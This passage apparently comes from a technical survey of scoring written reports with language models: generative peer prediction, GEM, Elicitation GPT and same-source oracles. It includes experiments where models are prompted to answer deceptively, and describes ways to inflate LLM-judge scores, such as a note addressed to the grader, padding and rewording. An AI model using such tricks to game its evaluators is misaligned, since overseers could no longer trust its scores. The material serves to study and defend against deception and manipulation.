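The forecast-only row is a problem for any explanation based on incentives, because that score achieved most of the reduction in sycophancy without depending on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have had an effect, since it states that surprisingly common answers earn a reward. But the robust version used the same prompt and did not reduce sycophancy, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation unless the reward for agreement cancelled its effect. They also suggest that responses with the majority answer tend to make better forecasts. It's unclear, though, what the model learns to forecast, because the prompt refers to the percentage of *people* who would say "true", while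 the program compares the forecast with the model's own responses.

The benefit also varied between models. Among four other models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, only Phi-3 became clearly less sycophantic on the true/false test, and only under the training prompt. Phi-3's checkpoint was the only one that the experimenters selected by looking at the right answers. In conversations where a user objects repeatedly over five turns, all five models held their position 0.2 to 1.0 turns longer on average, a statistically significant increase for three of them. Where right answers are available, ordinary fine-tuning on examples with varied user opinions works at least as well. It reduced changed answers to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation.

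A model that always says "true" never changes its answer, so fewer changed answers are not by themselves evidence of honesty. SmolLM3's accuracy also rose, which rules out this explanation in its case. Its answers under pressure now mostly match those it gives without pressure, so it has become more honest if its answers without pressure reflect its beliefs. The reward can't correct those beliefs, so it would preserve a model's errors, as Mytsyk and colleagues note.

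None of these studies gave a model a private signal that the experimenter knew. The detector prompts proposed for binary games would also work here, and would let the experimenter check both the model's answer and its forecast.

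## Scoring written reports with a language model as predictor

The Bayesian truth serum works only when there are few possible answers, because nobody can forecast what share of reviewers will write a particular paragraph. Miller and colleagues' original scheme needs no forecasts from reporters, but the operator must have a table of how often each pair of reports occurs. This table has only four cells when there are two labels, but for written reviews it would need a cell for every pair of possible texts.

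Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, replace the table with a language model, which can assign a probability to any text given the text before it. Their *generative peer prediction* gives a reviewer the score

$$\ln \Pr\nolimits_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is her review and $y$ is another person's review of the same item. Her score is high if the model finds the other review easy to predict after reading hers. This is Miller and colleagues' scheme with the logarithmic rule. It needs only two reviews of one item, so the operator doesn't have to collect forecasts or reports on many similar tasks.

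### From two reviews to a number

In the main version, a language model first rewrites each review as a list of short statements that begin with phrases such as "The reviewer appreciates" or "The reviewer criticizes". Its instructions are to leave out the paper's topics, methods and findings. This *preprocessing* is meant to remove writing style and the summary that opens many reviews, because two careless reviews of the same paper may share both.

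In a second prompt, a model is given the role of the paper's second reviewer, along with the first reviewer's list and a request for its own judgements. A program then feeds it the actual second reviewer's list in place of a reply, reads off the probability the model assigns to each token in turn, and adds up the logarithms. If the list had only three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the score would be −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41.

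Lu and colleagues also offer a version for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. GPT-4 rates how strongly one review supports or contradicts each statement in the other, from −3 to 3, and the score is the sum of the ratings. Each additional point means that the statement is roughly twice as likely. In one example, the ratings of nine statements add up to 14, which would mean that one review made the other more than 16,000 times as likely. The sum treats the statements as independent, although three of the nine are related complaints about the paper's plots. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the score is not an accurate estimate of the probability.

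### Why restating the abstract can earn nothing

Suppose a paper's abstract presents a faster training method, but its experiments leave out the strongest competing method. The peer's review praises the new method and criticises the missing comparison. The table gives invented probabilities that the model assigns to these two statements after reading different reports, and treats the statements as independent. The last two columns show how much each report raises the score compared with no report, first when the model sees only the report and then when it also sees the abstract.

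| Report | Praise | Criticism | Gain | Gain with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague ("interesting, but weak in places") | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Copied from the abstract | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Specific (describes the method, notes the missing comparison) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.77 | 2.08 |

Without the abstract, the copied report scores higher than the vague one because it makes the praise easier to predict. Once the model has the abstract, the probability of praise is 0.8 whatever the report, so copying no longer raises the score. The specific report still scores 2.08 higher than the copied one. Lu and colleagues call this variant the generative synopsis mechanism. Its score is $\ln \Pr_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the *synopsis*, which can be any summary that everyone can already see.

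If the peer doesn't mention the missing comparison, the specific report scores worse than the copied one. Suppose the reviewer has noticed the omission and correctly thinks that the peer will mention it with probability 0.4. If she includes it, the model also predicts a mention with probability 0.4, and her expected score on this part is 0.4 × ln 0.4 + 0.6 × ln 0.6 = −0.67. If she leaves it out, the model predicts a mention with probability 0.05, and her expected score is 0.4 × ln 0.05 + 0.6 × ln 0.95 = −1.23. Honesty raises her expected score by 0.56 because it makes the model's prediction match her own.

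### How accurate the predictor must be

That argument requires the model's forecast to be close to the truth. Lu and colleagues assume that, for every honest report $x$,

$$\sum_y \Pr(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\Pr(y\mid x)}{\Pr_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the average score that a reviewer loses because the operator uses the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. Their theorem also distinguishes three levels of effort. A reviewer can read the paper carefully and learn $X$, skim it and learn only a part $S$ of that, or not read it at all. If the peer reads carefully, learns $Y$ and reports it honestly, then:

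- a careful reader can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by misreporting;
- skimming lowers her expected score by at least $I(X;Y\mid S)-\varepsilon$;
- not reading lowers it by at least $I(X;Y)-\varepsilon$.

Here $I(X;Y)$ is the *mutual information* between the two reviewers' signals, which is how much knowing one raises the log probability of the other on average. $I(X;Y\mid S)$ is the same quantity for someone who already knows $S$. The operator can multiply the score until the difference makes up for the effort of careful reading, but this also multiplies what a reviewer might gain by misreporting.

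If the predictor is too inaccurate, honest reporting no longer maximizes the reviewer's expected score. Suppose that after reading the specific report, the model predicts that the peer will mention the missing comparison with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4. The error is 0.19, and the honest reviewer expects −0.87, which is still better than the −1.23 she would expect if she left the criticism out. If the model predicts 0.9, the error is 0.75 and she expects −1.42, so she would do better to leave the criticism out, even though she believes it is correct.

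Lu and colleagues call the assumption strong. It applies to the whole review, so small errors add up. An average error of 0.05 per token comes to 10 over a 200-token list, about the same as the average gap between human and GPT-3.5 reviews in one of their tests. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ directly, because that would require the true distribution of reviews.

Even a perfect predictor would guarantee only that honesty is an equilibrium. If all reviewers paste in the same text, the predictor can use each review to predict the next with near certainty, so everyone scores close to the maximum of zero.

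### Tests on paper and restaurant reviews

Lu and colleagues tested the scores on two sets of reviews. One had 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine learning conference held early enough that they could assume people had written the reviews. The other had 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. They drew two reviews of the same item, scored one against the other, then replaced the scored review with a worse version and scored that. They did this 500 times for papers and 1,000 times for restaurants, using Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, for the token probabilities.

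The table shows roughly how often the original review outscored its replacement. These percentages are estimates from the average and standard deviation of the score differences, which had a bell-shaped distribution. A score that ignored the content would give 50%.

| Replacement | Papers, token probabilities | Papers, rated statements | Restaurants, token probabilities | Restaurants, rated statements |
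|---|---|---|---|---|
| A review of another item | 84% | 70% | 68% | 58% |
| Every other sentence deleted | 63% | 62% | 53% | 52% |
| Every other statement deleted after preprocessing | 80% | 66% | 53% | 56% |

The average score fell in every case, and every drop was statistically significant except the one for sentence deletion in restaurant reviews with rated statements (p = 0.068). For restaurants, deleting half of a review barely lowered its score. Lu and colleagues suggest that these reviews are shorter and more varied, which makes them hard to predict. A much simpler predictor did about as well as token probabilities at recognising reviews of the wrong restaurant. It sorted statements into 30 groups and counted how often the groups had occurred together in past reviews.

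They also replaced human-written paper reviews with reviews that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote after reading the full paper, and the choice of variant mattered a great deal in this test.

| Text scored | Abstract given to the predictor | Human beats GPT-3.5 | Human beats GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessed | No | 70% | 56% |
| Preprocessed | Yes | 74% | 64% |
| Raw | No | 60% | 49% |
| Raw | Yes | 72% | 71% |

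The score computed from raw text without the abstract could not separate human reviews from GPT-4's, but it was the best at detecting a review of the wrong paper, probably because it rewarded shared summaries and terminology, which GPT-4 also supplies. Adding the abstract helped in both cases. Raw text with the abstract gave human reviews the clearest advantage over GPT-4's, but it hardly distinguished GPT-4's reviews from GPT-3.5's. Lu and colleagues suspect that this score reflected writing style, which the two GPT models share. If so, a reviewer could raise her score by making a model's review sound human.

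Payments based on these scores would be very noisy. Suppose writing a review takes $50 more of a person's time than pasting in one from GPT-4. With preprocessing and the abstract, the human reviews scored 5.4 higher on average, so the operator would have to pay about $9.30 per unit of score to cover the $50. The difference between the two payments would then have a standard deviation of about $140. Without the abstract, the standard deviation would be about $350.

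Deleting sentences or statements misreports by omission, so these tests give some evidence about honesty as well as effort. But no reviewer earned anything from the scores, and Lu and colleagues did not test more sophisticated manipulation. A review that criticises what its writer admired, or lists every common complaint whether or not it applies, would be a harder test.

### GEM: measuring the information in a review

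With the plain score, much depends on which peer the operator happens to choose. If each token lowers the log probability by 1 on average, a 200-token peer review gives a score 150 units lower than a 50-token one. This doesn't change the best report, since the reviewer can't affect the peer's length, but it makes scores hard to compare. In Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, the remedy is to subtract the log probability of the peer's review when the model has read no report:

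$$\text{GEM}(x,y)=\ln\Pr\nolimits_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)-\ln\Pr\nolimits_{\text{LM}}(y).$$

GEM stands for Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. Its average over many items would equal the mutual information between the reviews if the model's probabilities were right. In the toy case, the column of gains shows the GEM scores. A version called GEM-S adds the synopsis to both terms, as in the last column of the toy case.

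Mutual information suits this purpose because altering a review without rereading the paper can't add information about what a peer will write. Xu and colleagues prove that if one reviewer's texts are a noisier version of another's, the noisier texts' average GEM score over a very large dataset can be higher by at most the predictor's error. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) builds a wider family of text metrics on the same principle.

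Xu and colleagues compared GEM scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals in a graduate machine learning course. They scored each review against the other reviews of the same proposal, with Llama 3.1 8B as the predictor and GPT-4o for preprocessing. The rank correlation with the grades was 0.30 for raw text, 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S. GPT-4o reached 0.54 when it graded the reviews directly. Preprocessing and the synopsis both raised the correlation, but even GEM-S agreed only moderately with the instructor.

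To test resistance to manipulation, they altered human reviews of 300 papers from ICLR 2023. The table shows how much the average score changed, in standard deviations. A good score should decrease in the first three rows and not increase in the last three. For the final column, Llama 3.2 90B did the preprocessing instead of GPT-4o.

| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GEM, Llama preprocessing |
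|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.57 |
| The same, with GPT-4o filling the gaps | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Replaced by a review based only on the abstract | −0.19 | −0.57 | −0.08 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| Reworded by Llama 3.1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Padded with meaningless sentences | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.14 |

With GPT-4o preprocessing, neither rewording nor padding raised the score, whereas both raised the grades that GPT-4o gave directly. GEM-S was also much better than GEM at penalising reviews based only on the abstract, as the theory predicts. But a faithful rewording still lowered the score slightly, so an honest reviewer may score slightly lower because of how she writes.

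The last column shows how much this resistance depends on the preprocessing model. With Llama, padding raised the score more than writing from the abstract alone lowered it, and the correlation with the instructor's grades fell to 0.27. Mutual information ignores meaningless sentences only if they don't affect the predictor, and in practice a preprocessing model has to remove them first.

### Ranking models as reviewers

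Xu and colleagues also used GEM to compare 20 language models, released between 2023 and early 2025, as reviewers of the same ICLR papers. In this benchmark, GRE-bench, a model reads a paper and writes a review, and the score measures how well that review predicts the human reviews. New papers and reviews appear every year, so developers can avoid testing a model on reviews it has seen in training.

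The table shows selected results. The first three columns of scores use Llama 3.1 70B as the predictor. In the third, the synopsis also includes the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's own authors mention.

| Reviewer | GEM | GEM-S, abstract | GEM-S, abstract and authors' points | GEM, 8B predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.8 | 11.5 | 5.9 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 48.0 |
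| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.3 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.3 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 47.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 14.7 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 40.7 |

Larger models within a family tended to score higher. Several large models beat the human reviewers on the first two measures, but the humans scored highest when the synopsis included the authors' own points. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models repeat the contributions and limitations that the authors state, while human reviewers leave them out to save time. The choice of synopsis therefore affects which reviews score well and how the models rank. GPT-3.5 Turbo beats DeepSeek R1 on plain GEM but loses to it on both versions of GEM-S.

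The two predictors rank the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.93 on GEM, but the smaller one gives scores more than twice as high. If both were accurate, they would give the same amount of mutual information, so at least one must be far off. GEM is therefore safer for ranking models than for measuring mutual information. The error might lie mainly in the prediction without a report, where the predictor has not been shown what a list of judgements looks like. In that case, the error would inflate every reviewer's score without affecting anyone's incentive.

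Xu and colleagues checked whether the smaller predictor's probabilities were consistent with each other. The joint probability of two reviews should be the same whichever one the model reads first. Over 5,328 pairs, the joint probabilities from the two reading orders had a rank correlation of 0.94. Both probabilities fall as the reviews get longer, and length alone would produce a high correlation, so this is weaker evidence of consistency than the 0.94 suggests.

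### Obstacles to using the score

Preprocessing reduces the effects of style and filler, but it can also remove what an editor most wants to reward. If it deletes a paper's methods and findings, a correct objection to a proof and a mistaken one may both become "The reviewer questions a step in the proof". The scoring may also overvalue thoroughness, since a long list of real but minor points can make a peer's review easier to predict than one decisive objection would.

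The predictor may also have memorised the peer's review. The ICLR 2023 reviews were online before Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so papers that are new to the reviewing models may not be new to the predictor. If the predictor already gives a memorised statement a probability of 0.9, even a perfect report can raise its log probability by only 0.11, compared with 3.0 for a statement that starts at 0.05. A report that merely identifies the paper might also raise the probability of a memorised review. An operator can check for memorisation by comparing scores on reviews from before and after the predictor's training cutoff.

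Scoring takes a moderate amount of computation if a small predictor is good enough. For a paper with three reviews, a program has to preprocess three texts and make nine predictions, one for each of the six ordered pairs of reviews and three without a report. Xu and colleagues note that the 8B model fits on one modest graphics processor, but they rented two much more powerful ones for the 70B model.

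Access to token probabilities can be a bigger constraint. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial services usually did not provide them. The score also requires the probability of a text that someone else wrote, so a service that gives probabilities only for its own output is insufficient. Rating statements avoids this requirement but needs a capable model. When Llama 2 did the rating instead of GPT-4, deleting every other sentence from a paper review no longer lowered the average score.

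More recent work looks for better ways to get these numbers from prompts. *PromptNCE* (2026) asks a model to divide probability among several candidate texts and an "other" category. Without that category, the model would have to divide all the probability among the candidates, making each look too likely. The paper tests its estimates on three public datasets for which human data provide the correct values. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, also prompt a model to judge how two responses are related instead of how good they are. They replace the logarithmic measure of information with one that is easier to estimate reliably under adversarial manipulation. Under such manipulation, their method ranked the better of two responses higher 70% to 77% of the time, where chance is 50%.

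If token probabilities are available, an operator can also give the predictor examples to learn from. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses a score like GEM to evaluate and train models, first shows the predictor earlier questions with answers from both the model being scored and its peer. These examples give the predictor some evidence of how the two models' answers are related. Lu and colleagues' predictor had to infer this relationship from its general training.

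## Language models as judges and experts inside the scheme

In generative peer prediction, the language model acts as an *expert*. It predicts one report from another, and a formula turns its predictions into a score. A model in a payment scheme can also act as a *judge*, which reads a report and grades it directly, or as an *oracle*, which answers narrow questions about the report, such as whether it mentions a certain mistake. A formula then computes the payment from the oracle's answers. The three roles differ in how easily a misleading report can change the payment and in what the operator needs before she can use them.

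### Narrow questions and a known answer

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, use GPT-4 to apply a proper scoring rule to written text. They study courses in which students review each other's homework and an instructor reviews it too. GPT-4 first reads the instructor's reviews of one assignment and lists the points they raise. It then classifies each review as positive, negative or silent on each point, and the frequencies of these labels form a prior. Finally, it classifies a student's review the same way, and a formula compares the student's labels with the instructor's.

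Suppose the instructor finds a mistake in a proof's base case in 20% of submissions. A student's score for this point is as follows.

| Student's review | Instructor finds a mistake | Instructor finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a mistake | 1 | 0.375 |
| Calls the base case correct | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the proof expects a score of 0.5 whatever she writes, while one who knows the truth averages 0.7. (The table follows the paper's description of the rule. The printed formula swaps the two scores for wrong statements, so under it an uninformed student could expect 0.575 by always calling the base case correct.) The scheme assumes that a student either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing about it. A student who thinks a mistake is 30% likely does best to claim one outright, which scores 0.56 on average.

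Under this assumption, Wu and Hartline prove that a student does best by reporting honestly if the oracle makes no errors. If the oracle does make errors, they prove only that a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't score higher on average than she would by saying nothing. The oracle turns her text into some fixed set of claims, and no fixed set of claims scores higher on average than the prior. A student who has read the homework might still benefit from the oracle's errors.

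The table compares this score with grades that GPT-4 gave directly. The figures are rank correlations with the instructor's grades for the reviews and with the students' overall course grades.

| Course | Oracle, review grades | Judge, review grades | Oracle, course grades | Judge, course grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Algorithms 2 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
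| Mechanism design | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

Each course had only 12 to 24 students, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The oracle column also shows the most consistent of four formulas, which scores only the two topics with the most points. In the second algorithms course, the two formulas without this filter reached only about 0.33 with the review grades.

The judge was easy to manipulate. When Wu and Hartline added a note to each student review addressing the grader, the direct grades rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt warned about such attempts. They didn't run this test on the oracle, so only the theorem supports the claim that it resists manipulation. An oracle also needs a capable model. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the correlation with the review grades in the two algorithms courses fell from 0.65 to 0.18 and 0.11, mainly because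 GPT-3.5 summarised the instructor's reviews badly.

### Asking whether two reports share a source

Robertson and Koyejo use an oracle in a setting with no instructor. Their *overseer* reads two reports and judges whether both describe the same source. The score is the share of real pairs it recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. If it recognises 90% of real pairs and rejects 80% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.7. If it always answers "yes", the score is 0.

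On average, this score can't exceed the *total variation* between real and mismatched pairs, a measure of shared information that runs from 0 to 1. A careless overseer can therefore only underestimate the shared information. Robertson and Koyejo propose paying the overseer the sum of the reporters' scores, which gives it a reason to tell the pairs apart as well as it can. Their experiments used GPT-4o-mini with a fixed prompt as the overseer, so they tested the question without testing the payment.

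They avoid the logarithmic measure behind GEM because of their main theorem, which limits what a method can certify if it assumes nothing about the texts and only counts which ones occur together. From 100 pairs of reports, with a 5% allowance for unlucky samples, such a method can certify at most ln 400,000, or 12.9, units of logarithmic information. Each further unit takes about 65% more pairs. For total variation, the limit from the same 100 pairs is within 0.00001 of the measure's maximum. The theorem describes a worst case, so an operator can't use it to work out how wrong a GEM score is on ordinary reviews.

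The experiments covered ten tasks in translation, summarisation and peer review. For each task, about 30 differently prompted reporters wrote responses, some faithful and others distorted or lazy. The table shows how much higher good-faith reporters scored on average than the rest, in standard deviations. GPT-4o-mini did all three jobs.

| Task | Same-source question | Judge with reference | Judge without reference |
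|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 7.2 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Summaries of medical papers | 6.5 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| Translations of books | 3.1 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| Reviews of ICLR papers | 1.8 | 0.3 | −1.7 |

Without a reference, the judge rated the bad reports above the faithful ones on three of the ten tasks. With a reference, the judge beat the same-source question on two tasks. Peer review was hard for every method. Under the same-source question, a pair of faithful reviews outscored a pair with one bad review only 54% of the time, barely above chance.

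Robertson and Koyejo then made superficial changes to the Reddit summaries, such as altering letter case or adding padding. The same-source question still ranked pairs correctly more than 70% of the time, while the judge fell to between 54% and 67% with a reference and to about 50% without one. They didn't test a reporter that adds details from the source just to increase the overlap. The theory doesn't cover this strategy, because the reporter adds shared material instead of distorting what it knows.

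### An expert that predicts other answers

Narrow questions still require a model that can answer them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, an ICLR 2026 paper, tests whether a very weak model can evaluate much stronger ones if it only has to predict. Several participants answer the same question. An expert gives each answer, called the source, a GEM score for how much it helps to predict another participant's answer. A participant's total adds up these scores over all the other participants and all the experts. The GEM score is the log probability the expert gives the other participant's answer after reading the source, minus the log probability it gave before. The paper introduces a reward for the expert, equal to the sum of these two log probabilities, which is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to both forecasts. For example, if an expert gives an answer a probability of 0.3 before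 reading the source and 0.6 afterwards, the source gains 0.69. The expert could raise this to 1.79 by falsely stating 0.1 as its first forecast, but its own score would then fall by 1.10 whenever the other participant gave that answer.

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and the paper claims that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher payoff, but the proof of this covers only the participants. If every participant always gives the same answer, the experts can predict it with certainty and get their maximum payoff of 0. Experts that could influence participants would therefore have an incentive to make the participants' answers uninformative.

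The second theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes that everyone's prior comes from the same population and that these priors don't differ without limit. Honesty is then nearly an equilibrium in a large enough group, because a lie that exploits one expert's peculiar beliefs won't work on most of the others. With probability $1-\delta$, nobody can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating alone if there are at least

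$$\frac{16\,V}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{V}{\epsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right)$$

participants and as many experts. Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers. $V$ adds two limits, one on how much an answer can shift the log probability of another and one on how much two priors can differ about an answer. For a four-option question with $V=2$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 1,500 of each. For texts of up to 1,023 characters, the same values require about 1.6 million, and $V$ would realistically be much larger. The experiments used a handful of each. Detection did improve as participants and experts were added, which fits the theorem's reasoning, but the guarantee doesn't apply at that scale.

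### Weak experts and strong deceivers

The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and general knowledge. Participants had to write out their answers even when the original question was multiple choice, and the scoring never used the correct answers.

To test deception, the experimenters ran copies of one model, some told to answer honestly and others told to answer falsely but convincingly. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had from 135 million to 7 billion. The experts also served as judges, grading each answer from 1 to 10. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the grades were worse than random guessing at identifying honest answers. Peer scores still identified honest answers when the participant was more than 100 times the expert's size, and tended to work better as the gap grew.

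The paper's explanation is that a capable expert can work out the likely answer alone, so the source's answer changes its prediction little. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a truthful source improves its prediction a lot and a deceptive one worsens it a lot, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

The effect of size looks less regular in a further experiment, which counted how often an honest copy outscored a deceptive copy of the same model. The table summarises each expert's results over six participant models, ranging from 360 million to 7 billion parameters.

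| Expert | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 54% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44% | 70% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 81% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 67% | 62% |

The smallest expert did improve against larger participants, from 54% against copies of itself to 80% against a model with 3 billion parameters. But the largest Qwen model was the best expert and the other model of that size was one of the worst, so size alone is evidently a poor guide to choosing an expert.

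Peer scores are less informative about whether an answer is correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. For the scores given by a judge of 7 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.24. The paper notes that correlations are always low when one variable is simply right or wrong, but this doesn't explain a negative one. When averaged by domain, peer scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.50 overall, about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to 0 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

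The number of deceptive participants also matters. With Mistral 7B as the expert and four copies of Llama 3.1 8B as participants, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better. With the 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored better when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

### Restoring a model's truthfulness

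The experimenters also used peer scores in training. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with SmolLM, a 135-million-parameter model they had not fine-tuned. From these scores they built 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring one. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on pairs chosen by a judge restored less, even when the judge was Mistral 7B, a model about 50 times larger than SmolLM.

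The comparison with the judges is the strongest part of this evidence, since all three methods could draw on honest text from undamaged copies of Llama. But three of the four copies were honest, which is when peer scores work best. The experimenters also fixed the pairs before training, so the damaged model could not try new answers and find false ones that score well. The paper concludes that the method withstands optimisation pressure, but a model that could search for high scores would put much more pressure on the expert.

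### How much depends on untrained models

Both theorems are about participants that try to maximise their scores. The evaluation experiments used ordinary models that had never been trained on the score and answered as their prompts instructed. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* acknowledges that, according to the theory alone, the evaluation should work only for models trained on the score. It argues that the method may work anyway, because training an ordinary Llama on peer scores barely changed its accuracy. This suggests that such models already behave much as the theory requires.

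That result could have other causes. If the differences in score between honest answers are mostly noise, training on them will change the model little. The model may also answer correctly wherever it can already, so its accuracy would stay the same even if it disclosed more of its doubts.

Most of the evaluation evidence therefore shows that the score differs between two kinds of text, but some experiments tested more than that. The experimenters compared participants from different model families, and also groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, to rule out the possibility that honest answers merely resemble each other. They also tested a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human approval, without being instructed to deceive. The pattern was similar in each case.

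The test closest to the theory changed one participant's answers from honest to deceptive and kept everyone else's fixed. With the 360-million-parameter expert, the honest answers scored higher overall, whatever the mix of honest and deceptive participants. For honesty to be an equilibrium, it must score at least as well as every possible lie in this comparison, but the experiment tested only lies produced by a prompt.

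### Human agreement against resistance to manipulation

The studies so far used different texts and manipulations. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* compares the main approaches on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. It checks whether a score agrees with human ratings, whether it falls when a text loses content, and whether it stays the same when someone rewrites the text to look better without adding information.

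The paper also introduces a finer version of the same-source question. A model splits a reference text into single statements and checks which ones the report supports, then does the same with a reference for an unrelated item. In a simple version, a report that supports six of ten statements from the matching reference and two of ten from the unrelated one scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Generic praise supports about the same number of statements from each reference, so it scores close to zero.

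In the table, the correlation is an average over the four datasets with numerical human ratings.

| Evaluator | Correlation with human ratings | Failed to penalise lost content (of 37 tests) | Rewarded manipulation (of 30 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.47 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.44 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.42 | 10 | 26 |
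| GEM | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| Statement support | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |
| Same-source question, whole report | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |

Judges agreed best with people but were by far the easiest to manipulate. This weakness comes more from the task of judging than from the model, because Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge and none when it answered the narrow questions. Judges also rewarded reports that another model had written from very little material, such as the question or the abstract alone. On medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded such answers 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals.

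Counting failed tests can mislead in both directions. A score passes a manipulation test if it shows no significant increase, so a score that hardly responds to anything will pass. This probably helped the whole-report question, which also missed 15 of the 37 losses of content. GEM, on the other hand, failed a test in which a model reworded and reorganised reviews, although its score rose by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. Some of the researchers had helped invent GEM and the statement-support score. They also tested only fixed manipulations, and a model trained against a score may find others.

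### Letting a model settle the question

*Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) proposes a scheme in which participants describe what they know in ordinary language, and a language model determines both the answer to the question and each participant's payment.

The paper's example has two hidden bits, $X$ and $Y$, and asks whether they differ. Three participants each have a clue about $X$ that is right two thirds of the time, and three others have similar clues about $Y$. A participant who knows only one clue can't do better than a coin toss, so nobody has a reason to bet in a prediction market. A model that reads all six reports can take the majority view on each bit. Each majority is right 74% of the time, so the final answer is right about 62% of the time. That is better than a coin toss but short of the "high probability" the paper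 mentions.

If the true answer becomes known later, the model's forecasting error determines the payments. If it doesn't, participants earn more when the model finds their reports consistent. Della Penna proves that honesty is then an equilibrium if the model understands the subject well enough and any false report stands out against the others. He calls these conditions very strong and gives no experiments. His example doesn't meet the second condition, because honest clues are wrong a third of the time and a lie looks like an honest error. A payment for consistency could also reward participants who all tell the same false story. And since the model's own assessment sets the payment, the scheme may share the weaknesses of a language model judge.

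### Choosing an evaluator

The choice depends mainly on whether trusted answers exist and whether the reporters can adapt to the score.

| Situation | Evaluator | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters gain nothing from a high grade | Judge, with a reference if possible | One grade per report |
| Trusted answers exist, reporters want high scores | Oracle with a proper scoring rule | Several trusted texts on similar tasks, a capable model |
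| No trusted answers, several reports on each item | Oracle that checks support for statements | Many short questions, reports on unrelated items |
| The same, with models too strong for any available judge | Small expert | Token probabilities, mostly honest participants |
| The answer emerges only from combining reports | Self-resolving model | Heavy overlap in what participants know, no experimental support yet |

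An expert needs more compute than a judge, but not prohibitively more. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports that, on about 37,000 questions, an expert with 7 billion parameters takes 20 to 80 hours on a powerful graphics processor to compare two models, while a judge of the same size takes 10 to 30 hours to grade one. The gap widens with more participants, because a judge grades each answer once while an expert makes a prediction for every ordered pair of participants.

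Before relying on any of these evaluators, an operator should test it on questions with known answers. She can have a model answer each question honestly and then deceptively, and count how often the honest answer scores higher. If the true rate is 60%, about 100 questions are enough for the difference from chance to reach twice its standard error. The paper recommends testing several experts this way and keeping the best. She should then confirm the choice on new questions, since the top scorer among several usually looks better than it is. She should also check each subject separately.

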